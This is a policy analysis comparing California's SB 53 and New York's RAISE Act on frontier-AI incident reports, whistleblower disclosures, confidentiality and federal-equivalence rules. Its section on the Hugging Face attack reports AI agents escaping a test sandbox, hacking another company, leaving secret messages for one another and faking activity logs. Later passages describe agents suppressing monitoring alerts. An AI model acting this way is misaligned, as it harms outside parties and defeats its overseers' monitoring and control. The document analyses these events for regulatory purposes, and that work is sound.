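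New York's office could make it harder for developers to rely on a short statement by adopting a rule that requires technical detail after an incident. Federal law would still protect classified results, but a company with sensitive unclassified results would have to persuade the office to write an exception into the rule.

### What employees may disclose

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code gives the state another source of information, which the company does not control. It covers staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53, and they may also report if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work specifically and substantially endangers the public, even if the company has broken no law.

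Besides the attorney general and federal authorities, the employee may tell a manager or a colleague with power to investigate the problem. The list does not include Cal OES, so an employee who contacted it instead would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. That law, which SB 53 leaves in place, also protects employees who do other jobs. It protects reports to any government agency but mainly covers violations of law.

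Employees can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

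The four-item form does not apply to what employees disclose, so an employee could give the attorney general whole test results, including passages the company had redacted from its public report. This is the least controlled way for sensitive information to reach the state.

Federal secrecy law applies to employees as well. Section 1107.1 protects them from their employer, but a state cannot authorize anyone to disclose classified material. An employee worried about classified results would have to take them to a federal official cleared to receive them, rather than to the state. California protects that disclosure too, although Frazier and Lehane describe state regulation as getting in the way of a federal response.

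### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53 (Mission Local, 2026). He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, but his claim is more doubtful for the fourth.

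Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so no report was due on this ground, regardless of which files the agents accessed.

Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk is a closer fit. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of conduct. But the definition also sets thresholds for casualties and property damage. Stolen data could count toward the damage, because SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, yet no public estimate comes near the required $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the risk materializes whenever a model behaves in one of the listed ways, however small the harm. That reading would leave out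 the thresholds that make the risk catastrophic, and it would make almost any successful cyberattack by a frontier model reportable.

Loss of control describes the attack better than any other item on the list, but it also requires death or bodily injury, so the attack did not qualify.

The deception item does not require an injury. It applies if the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls or monitoring, and did so in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

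There is evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring, though it matters whether the agents meant to mislead OpenAI or some other part of the test.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for evaluations as covering the attack, but the statutory wording is narrower. In the statute, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. KQED reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. A test of whether a model can hack a practice target is not designed to find out whether the model will falsify the company's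 records. OpenAI could reply that hacking always involves some deception, so a hacking test invites it. But that argument applies much better to deceiving the practice target than to deceiving OpenAI.

A swarm of agents that breaks out of its test environment, attacks a real company and alters its own logs seems to be good evidence that a future model could do much worse. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and showed no sign of seeking mass harm. The statute does not define how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material".

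There is a reasonable case that OpenAI owed California a report, but it depends on what the faked logs were for. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have taken them into account. If OpenAI already knew about the logs on 21 July, when it announced that its models were responsible, a California report would have been due by 5 August. New York's law, which uses the same four definitions but was not yet in force, would have allowed three days on the same facts. Neither state has a good-faith exception for a developer that wrongly decides an incident is not reportable.

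A later discovery at OpenAI raises a similar issue outside of testing. According to Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against the company, which the Associated Press describes as a public-nuisance case, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No evaluation exclusion would apply to ordinary internal use. But the statute covers a model that uses deceptive techniques, and being able to disable monitoring does not show that an agent deceived anyone.

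The attack also shows how poorly the reporting threshold matches what national-security officials care about. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads AI and national-security work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same attack by a foreign state would probably be called a dangerous act of cyber-espionage. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but as far as Cal OES was concerned, no state law required the company to tell it.

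California may lower its reporting threshold. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has also asked the state for stronger rules. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

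The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of a 15-day one, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December.

A lower threshold would make the lack of a right to redact more important. A report of a death caused by a model usually describes something already public, but a report that a model found a way into a company's servers could describe a weakness the company hasn't yet repaired. The developer would have two days to decide how to word it. If California widens the duty, it would make sense to let developers leave out technical details of an unrepaired flaw, as long as they tell Cal OES they have done so.

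### The reporting channels so far

Cal OES has set up an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence, although only large developers have to send summaries. It describes the portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information on cyber threats. The page gives no count of the submissions received.

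No developer is publicly known to have filed an incident report under SB 53. This is weak evidence that none has been filed, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymized figures until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company's models had reached its thresholds for an incident report. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and they conclude that the state must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

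New York's AI oversight office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It has since opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers that want a different schedule will have to ask for one.

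The state is also adding people who could use the reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November. A new research center at Binghamton University, a state university, will evaluate advanced models and help her office review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The center's announced role covers the published frameworks, and the announcement does not give its researchers access to the confidential reports.

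## Who may see the reports and what becomes public

Once a report reaches Cal OES or the New York office, officials must decide who may read it, whether to pass it on and what to tell the public. Both statutes govern each decision, but New York's generally gives officials more discretion.

### Access inside the state offices

Internal-use summaries get the most protection. California's law requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information". The New York Senate's bill calls for "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to staff "authorized to know the information". Both also require the office to protect the reports from unauthorized access.

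The phrase "need to know" comes from the federal system for classified information, where an official must have both a security clearance and a reason to see the particular document. California's law requires the reason but not the clearance. In New York, the office chooses whom to authorize, so an authorized person could open a summary unrelated to their work.

The difference between "necessary" and "reasonable" would matter most after a leak. If an office had kept its summaries on a shared drive that thirty people could open because separate storage was expensive, New York could argue that this was reasonable given the cost. California would have more trouble defending it, since an expensive precaution can still be necessary.

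The access rules apply to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". A developer must state in an incident report whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the rules arguably also cover reports of incidents that were. Neither statute limits which staff may read a report about a model already on the market. California also doesn't limit which staff may read employees' disclosures to the attorney general.

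Neither law requires people who handle the reports to pass a background check, take training or sign a nondisclosure agreement. Neither sets its own penalty for an official who leaks a report, or mentions the contractors who may run the computers that store the reports.

### Public-records requests

Anyone can ask a state agency for its records under California's Public Records Act or New York's Freedom of Information Law. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from the Public Records Act. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the Freedom of Information Law.

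New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It describes the internal-use documents as reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The drafters probably copied the cross-reference from SB 53, which arranges these duties differently. A journalist could argue that these documents are therefore not exempt. A court would probably disagree, because section 1421 requires no such report and the exemption would otherwise refer to nothing. The office could also rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. Still, the mistake is in the clause that protects the most sensitive documents the office will hold, and lawmakers could easily correct it.

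An exemption lets the state withhold a report, but it doesn't forbid officials to talk about the incident. Cal OES has already discussed one case publicly, the Hugging Face attack, at the August hearing. The exemption also doesn't clearly cover the fact that a company filed a report. If someone requested a log of the companies that had filed, Cal OES could choose to argue for withholding it under California's catch-all exemption, which applies when secrecy clearly serves the public better than disclosure.

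### Sending reports to other governments

In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When they do, they "shall strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still send a report if the risk is serious. They don't have to record their reasons, consult a federal agency or tell the developer, which might never learn that its report was shared.

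New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act's suggested factors for this decision include the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general. It "may consider" the risks to national security, though it could do so even without that clause. The act doesn't define "governmental entities", and the phrase could include a city police department, another state or perhaps a foreign government.

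California's list of what officials may pass on omits internal-use summaries. Courts often read such a list as excluding whatever it leaves out, and the need-to-know rule supports that reading. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could find flaws in industrial control software, Cal OES would have no clear authority to give it to the FBI. The state may therefore hold a warning that the responsible federal agency never sees, which is an odd result for a law that critics accuse of intruding on national security. New York's wording avoids this problem.

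Neither law requires the state to share information with any federal agency. An older California statute, available from Counsel Stack, comes closer. It created the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the SB 53 reporting portal, and lists the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard among the center's members. It also directs the center to coordinate closely with Homeland Security, including by sharing cyber threat information received from private companies.

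Some incident reports will contain that kind of information, so the center arguably must share them. SB 53 is newer and more specific, so its "may" probably prevails. In practice, though, a California official who wanted to alert the FBI would already have a working relationship with it. The center's members also include universities, community colleges and an association of utilities, so there is good reason to limit the summaries to people who need them.

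The center must also write an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook by 1 January 2027 to encourage companies to share information on AI-related threats. Threat information shared under the playbook may go only to approved state employees and contractors, which on its face excludes the FBI. If a company described the same flaw in an SB 53 incident report and under the playbook, the state could share only the incident report's description with the federal government.

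The protections weaken once a report leaves the office that received it. New York keeps a transmitted report exempt from the state's records law, but neither state can exempt a report from the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold a report, a federal agency would have to rely on that act's exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. California's legislature has a separate open-records statute, with its own exemptions, and SB 53 doesn't mention it. Neither state requires recipients to follow the access rules of the office that sent the report.

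### What the annual reports will reveal

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. California's attorney general must produce a similar report about employee disclosures. New York's office must start reporting on 1 January 2028. All three must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the attorney general must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

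New York's report is broader and must include recommended changes to the act and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office must anonymize only the incident figures, so it could discuss a company by name elsewhere in the report if the information wasn't otherwise protected.

Neither statute requires the state to publish these reports. Cal OES sends its report to the governor and the legislature, and New York's office sends its report to the governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members. California's report will almost certainly become public. The California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) refers readers to a public website for reports filed by the same route, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page already lists reports from the Cybersecurity Integration Center. The New York act doesn't exempt the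 annual report from records requests, so anyone could request it.

Cal OES's count of AI incidents may not arrive on time. LAist, a Los Angeles news organization, reported that the agency was late with its reviews of past disasters, including an unfinished one on a 2021 oil spill in Orange County. The agency replied that the work varies with the scale and complexity of each disaster. A count of AI incidents should be much easier to produce than a disaster review.

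Anonymity is hard to preserve with so few companies. New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. If the list had seven names, readers would know that an anonymous incident probably happened at one of those companies, and they could often guess which one from the news. Officials who worry about this may publish less, perhaps only a total with no breakdown by type.

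A total of zero might be the most informative result, even though it would identify nobody. If Cal OES reports in January that it reviewed no incidents in 2026, the public will know that either OpenAI never filed a report on the Hugging Face attack or Cal OES didn't count it. A total of one would mean much less, because the report might have come from a member of the public.

### Security clearances

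State officials can hold federal security clearances, although Lehane argued that only the federal government has the classified systems needed to prevent the gravest risks. Under Executive Order 13549, which President Obama issued in 2010, a federal agency can sponsor state officials for clearances, normally up to the Secret level and higher case by case for those with a demonstrated need. A governor can receive classified information without a background investigation after signing a nondisclosure agreement.

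Staff at Cal OES and the New York office are therefore eligible for a clearance, but neither statute requires the people who read the reports to have one. They need a clearance to compare a company's account with what intelligence agencies know, though not to read the reports themselves, which will normally be unclassified. A Secret clearance would be of limited use, because much of the intelligence on foreign weapons programs is classified at a higher level.

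States can already make this comparison at fusion centers, which are state or local government offices where police and emergency officials work alongside federal analysts. The federal government shares classified threat reports with these centers over a secure network. California's is the State Threat Assessment Center, which is also a member of the Cybersecurity Integration Center. New York's is run by the State Police, but the RAISE Act gives it no role. The rewrite also moved the reports away from the state's homeland security division, which works regularly with federal security agencies.

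The states' lack of cleared staff is therefore a real problem, and a more serious one in New York, but it is a weak argument for excluding them. The federal government decides whom to sponsor for clearance, so it could clear a few analysts in each state if it wanted them to understand the threat.

### The comparison with protected infrastructure information

The federal government already shares information about security weaknesses with states. Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program in 2002 because companies that ran power plants, pipelines and similar facilities feared that telling the government about their weak points would lead to publicity or lawsuits. A company volunteers the information and asks for protection. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the program, can then share the information with state and local governments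 that agree to the program's rules. To see it, a state official needs training, relevant duties, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement, but no security clearance.

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Protected infrastructure information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it? | Internal-use reports: staff with a specific need to know | Internal-use reports: staff authorized to know | Trained users with homeland-security duties and a need to know |
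| Must state readers sign a nondisclosure agreement? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the public request it? | Exempt under state law | Exempt under state law | Exempt under federal, state and local law |
| Can the state pass it on? | Yes, after strongly considering the risks; internal-use summaries probably not | Yes, at the office's discretion | Only with the company's written consent |
| Can the state use it in a civil lawsuit? | Yes | Yes | Not without the company's written consent, if it submitted the information in good faith |
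| Does the law punish leaks? | Not in the act itself | Not in the act itself | Yes, with up to a year in prison for federal employees |

The states had good reason not to copy the limit on lawsuits. Congress offered it to persuade companies to volunteer information, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure, partly so that the state can check on the companies. An attorney general who couldn't use an incident report in court would struggle to prove that it was false. Developers can't use the federal program to avoid these duties, because it doesn't stop a state from obtaining the same facts under its own laws.

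The states could, however, adopt training, nondisclosure agreements and penalties for leaks without weakening enforcement. New York's office could probably require training and nondisclosure agreements for its own staff without legislation. If federal officials accept these conditions as protection for information about a dam's weak points, a state office that met them seems fit to hold a two-page summary about an AI model.

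### What the audit and breach record shows

State agencies have exposed confidential data before. In June 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally made personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry gun permits accessible through a public website. An outside investigation blamed poor training and oversight. The attorney general heads the department, which now receives employee reports under SB 53.

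Fusion centers had a worse breach in 2020, when hackers took a large collection of police and intelligence files from a private company that hosted websites for many of the centers, including the one for Northern California. Activists then published the files. Security clearances did not prevent the breach because the hackers got the files from a contractor's server. Neither AI law mentions contractors, though the general duty to protect internal-use reports from unauthorized access should extend to them.

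The federal record isn't reassuring either. In January 2024 hackers broke into an online system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have had access. The agency also runs the program for protected infrastructure information, and the system held much the sort of material that critics fear the states will lose.

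There is less evidence about Cal OES itself. Every state agency must report on its own internal controls, and Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) certifies that its controls are adequate. The report is a self-assessment of the whole agency and does not test its computer security. The only risk it describes in detail is the loss of experienced staff, since about 11 percent of the workforce will become eligible to retire within five years. That matters for a task that may depend on a few people who understand frontier models. The California Governor's Office (2026) says that the state updated its cybersecurity plan this year to help agencies defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks.

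New York's office has no track record yet, but its funding is reliable. The act lets the Department of Financial Services charge large developers the full cost of running the office, so the office can hire specialists without competing for tax revenue.

### Security against accountability

The security worry is that a small state office will hold a list of weaknesses in the most powerful AI models. Only the state offices will hold summaries from all the large developers, which would let a foreign intelligence service compare the companies. A spy who could get into one company would have little use for the state's copy of its reports, because the company's own servers contain everything in them and far more. The same summaries will soon be in two offices, so a thief can choose the one with the weaker defenses.

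The worry about accountability is that the public can't find out whether a company reported an incident or whether the state acted on it. So far, the public has learned about the Hugging Face attack from sources other than these reports. Mission Local reported that the details came from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access, and that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew.

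Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told the state's investigators that there had been more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegations are unproven, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accused the company of stonewalling its investigation, while OpenAI said it had engaged constructively. The public learned the larger number only because the state sued. If SB 53 had required reports of all 80 incidents, Cal OES would have included them in an anonymized total the following January.

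At present, the worry about accountability is stronger than the worry about security. The incident reports are short, and most reportable incidents will already be in the news. The secrecy also hides whether companies are complying, which is information of little use to an attacker. After allowing time for repairs, either state could confirm that a company had filed a report about a publicly known incident without revealing any weakness.

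The balance may change if California adopts the recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November. Licensed auditors would test frontier models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. Those findings could include test questions and methods for defeating safeguards, which a developer may now remove from its public report. An attacker could use that material directly, so limiting access to staff with a need to know would not be enough. The state would also need the training, agreements and penalties that protect infrastructure information.

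## Complying through an equivalent federal rule

California and New York each let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's rule on reporting critical safety incidents, once the state office has formally accepted the federal rule as equivalent. The two provisions, section 22757.13(h) to (j) of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1422(8) to (10) of New York's General Business Law, use nearly the same wording.

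### How the route works

The state office first adopts a regulation that designates "one or more federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents". The federal document must contain standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and it must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". It does not have to require any report to the state.

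Under both statutes, the office "may" designate a document but is not required to, even if a perfect match exists. In California, anyone can petition a state agency to adopt a regulation, and the agency must respond within 30 days but can refuse.

Because guidance documents qualify, the federal government could offer an equivalent to a state rule without passing a law. For example, a federal agency could publish a short document recommending that AI developers report serious incidents to it within three days, and the states could designate that document. Developers wouldn't have to follow the guidance, but they could choose to follow it in place of the state rule.

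The developer next declares to the office that it intends to comply through the federal document. Neither statute prescribes a form for the declaration or lets the office reject it. A competitor can keep reporting to the state, so two companies with the same kind of incident might report to different governments.

From then on, the state must treat the developer as compliant "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards. If it doesn't meet them, it has violated the state law. A developer that declares its intent to follow federal guidance therefore gives the state attorney general grounds to sue over a document that the federal government itself might be unable to enforce. (Whether a state may punish breach of a federal rule at all is a constitutional question.)

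This part of the route is broader than it needs to be, because it covers any failure to comply with the designated document, not just a failure to report. If California designated a federal statute that also required safety testing, a developer that had declared its intent to comply with it and then skipped a test would violate SB 53, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require testing. The state could avoid this by designating only the statute's reporting provisions. Even if it designated the whole statute, the fines wouldn't clearly apply to the skipped test, because the penalty clauses cover failures to report incidents, not every breach of a designated rule.

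A developer can withdraw its declaration at any time and return to the state rule. The office must revoke its designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, for example because an agency has lengthened the deadline. But revoking a regulation normally requires the same public notice and comment period as adopting one, which could delay the revocation by months.

If the federal agency withdrew its rule, a developer could argue that it remained compliant until the state revoked the designation, even though it no longer had to report to anyone. The state would reply that a company can't comply with a rule that no longer exists. The office could prevent the dispute by writing the designation to end automatically if the federal rule does.

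### What the route leaves in place

Following an equivalent federal rule replaces only the duty to report incidents. A large developer must still publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish transparency reports, and send the state its internal-use summaries. The ban on false or misleading statements also remains.

The route therefore does little for critics who worry mainly about secrecy. Even if the federal government set up a complete incident-reporting system, the more sensitive internal-use summaries would still go to both state offices every quarter.

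A developer that follows the federal rule complies with all of section 22757.13 in California, but only with subdivision 3 of section 1422 in New York. The practical difference is small because incident reporting is the only duty that California's section imposes on developers. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in the section before it. New York puts both duties in one section, so if it had copied California's wording exactly, developers that follow the federal rule would also have been excused from sending the summaries.

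New York's narrower wording also preserves any requirement its office adds later. If the office required developers to explain an incident's cause after 30 days, a company using the federal route would probably still have to do so.

More importantly, New York requires developers using the route to send its office a copy of each federal incident report when they send it to the federal authorities. California does not, so Cal OES might never learn of an incident unless the developer or the federal agency chose to tell it, or the incident was in the news. Cal OES's yearly report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so its total could fall because developers had switched to the federal route, even if the number of incidents had not changed.

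New York's copying rule could give the state more sensitive information than its own reporting rule does. The state's form has four items, but a federal form might also require the developer to explain how an attacker got in and which safeguards failed. The developer would have to send all of that to the New York office, with no express right to redact it, unless federal law prohibited the disclosure. California's version keeps such details from the state but may leave its emergency officials uninformed.

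### A federal rule with a 10-day deadline

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report the same four kinds of incident within 10 days of discovery, and to give notice within 24 hours if lives were at risk. Cal OES could designate the rule as stricter than California's, which allows 15 days. New York's office would struggle to call the rule "substantially equivalent", because 10 days is more than three times as long as the 72 hours New York allows.

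On 1 March, a developer learns that someone used its model to make a chemical weapon that injured 60 people. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour notice doesn't apply. The reports would be due as follows:

| Recipient | If neither state has designated the federal rule | If only California has |
|---|---|---|
| New York office | 4 March | 4 March |
| Federal agency | 11 March | 11 March |
| Cal OES | 16 March | No report due |

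California's designation saves the company one short report, the one with the latest deadline. The company must still meet New York's deadline, which falls a week before the federal agency's.

New York's office would find it hard to excuse a slower federal deadline on the ground that the federal reports are more thorough. New York compares the federal rule with subdivision 3, which deals almost entirely with when and to whom a developer must report. The contents of the report are in subdivision 1. The office could still try to judge the federal rule as a whole, since a 10-day rule that also covered near misses and required a full account of the cause might produce better information than a hasty report after three days.

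A federal rule without a 24-hour notice requirement would have trouble qualifying as equivalent in either state, because that notice is one of the state requirements it would replace.

A state can also end this option by tightening its own law. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's administration recommended in November, the federal 10-day rule would no longer be equivalent and Cal OES would have to revoke the designation. Even a 72-hour federal deadline, which would match New York's, might then be too long for California.

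### Whether any federal rule qualifies

New York's office can't designate a federal document until the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cal OES has been able to since 1 January 2026, but only by adopting a regulation, which ordinarily requires published notice and at least 45 days for public comment. The bigger obstacle in both states is finding a federal document that meets the conditions.

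On timing, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the strongest existing candidate for an equivalent federal rule. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. The duty begins only when CISA's implementing rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it.

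CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline matches New York's and is much shorter than California's, but CIRCIA covers only cyber incidents. A developer might have to report the theft of a model's weights by hackers. If a model taught someone to make a nerve agent, that would not be a cyber incident, and a model deceiving the staff who monitor it probably wouldn't be one either. CIRCIA also doesn't require 24-hour notice of danger to life. Its only 24-hour deadline is for reporting ransom payments.

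A state would also struggle to show that CIRCIA is intended to address "the catastrophic risk", since both states define that risk by what a frontier model does. Congress was concerned with attacks on infrastructure, whoever or whatever carried them out. A state could argue that covering cyberattacks by AI is enough because they are one part of catastrophic risk, but it would still have to explain why a law that leaves out biological weapons is substantially equivalent. Each designated document must meet all the conditions, so the state probably couldn't combine several federal rules that each meet only some of them.

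CIRCIA bars a state from regulating a company based on information obtained solely through the company's CIRCIA reports, unless the state expressly lets companies meet their state reporting duties by reporting to CISA. A designation would arguably be that kind of express permission, so it could let the state use those reports against the company.

CIRCIA also has an equivalence clause. A company that must already report similar information to another federal agency within a similar time doesn't have to report it again to CISA, but only if the two agencies have an agreement and a system for sharing the reports. New York achieves something similar by requiring copies of the federal report, whereas California would accept the federal report without any arrangement to see it.

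**Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.** In August 2024 the Center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to their major new models before and after release. The blog post *US States Pass AI Laws Despite Federal Pushback* (thesolai, 2026) says that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since signed evaluation agreements. These agreements come much closer than CIRCIA to the purpose the states require, because the Center tests models for dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cybersecurity.

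But the Center's 2024 announcement described testing and joint research, with no deadline for reporting incidents. It is also unclear whether an agreement between an agency and a single company counts as a "law, regulation, or guidance document". Testing a model before release can't replace a duty to report incidents afterwards, because a model that passes every test might still help someone build a weapon months later.

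On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these is incident reporting, which an equivalent federal rule would have to cover. Being voluntary wouldn't disqualify the agreement, because the states accept guidance that merely "states standards", but a state would have to decide whether a pledge signed by companies counts as a federal guidance document.

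A federal agency could still turn the accord into written guidance. If that guidance set a 72-hour reporting deadline, required 24-hour notice in emergencies and included definitions covering the states' four kinds of incident, both states could designate it. The Center would be a natural choice to write the guidance and receive the reports. This would be a much smaller step than an act of Congress, although the agency would need staff to read the reports.

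Congress may also pass frontier AI rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the frontier provisions of the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, closely track the three state laws. But the draft would also bar state laws of this kind, which would leave little room for a state to designate a federal rule as equivalent.

### Where the clause came from

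Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed its transparency requirements for frontier developers in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In August, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom and asked that California treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53, which included the federal-equivalence route, at the end of September.

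The timing is consistent with the route being a response to OpenAI's request, but doesn't prove that it was. If it was a response, it gave OpenAI much less than the company asked for. The state must first accept the federal document by regulation, so a company's signature alone is not enough. European commitments don't count. The federal document replaces only incident reporting, whereas OpenAI's proposal would have covered the state's requirements for frontier developers generally.

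New York's drafters evidently worked from California's clause, since both statutes refer to "the catastrophic risk" where "catastrophic risk" would be more natural. Illinois repeats the phrase. New York mainly added the duty to send copies and the narrower reference to subdivision 3.

A rival bill in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, illustrates the broader approach. It would protect a developer from liability for a "critical harm", such as 100 deaths from an AI-assisted weapon, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol would count as meeting the publication conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. A testing agreement with a federal agency would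 also be enough, as long as it let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market.

These are the same two alternatives OpenAI had proposed to Newsom. Under SB 53, a developer can gain at most permission to report an incident to a different office, but under the rival bill, an agreement to let the government test its models could help protect it from victims' claims. The rival bill would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, and no state official would have to decide that those requirements were adequate.

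### California's yearly review of definitions

A federal rule can replace a state one more easily if both cover the same companies. Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend to the legislature whether to change them.

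The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department's recommendation must align with it "to the extent that it is consistent with the purposes of this chapter". The department doesn't have to follow federal guidance, so guidance carries less weight here than under the federal-equivalence route.

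The current threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government about models they were training above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU uses a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

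If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^27, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it conflicted with the purposes of SB 53. The department could argue that it does conflict, because a higher threshold would exempt models that are still dangerous. But the legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a higher threshold would serve that aim. The department must also prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company work out before training whether the law will cover it.

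The review can't change the law by itself, because only the legislature can amend the definitions. It also leaves out the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine what a developer must report. If a federal rule required reports of every serious cyberattack by an AI model, even one that caused no injuries, the department wouldn't have to recommend the same for California in its review.

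New York has no separate review of definitions, but its office recommends changes in a yearly report. An early version of Illinois's frontier AI law, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have had a state department recommend updates to definitions and standards. The enacted law has no such review, though its yearly report must also include any recommended changes.

### How Illinois compares

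Illinois enacted its law as SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

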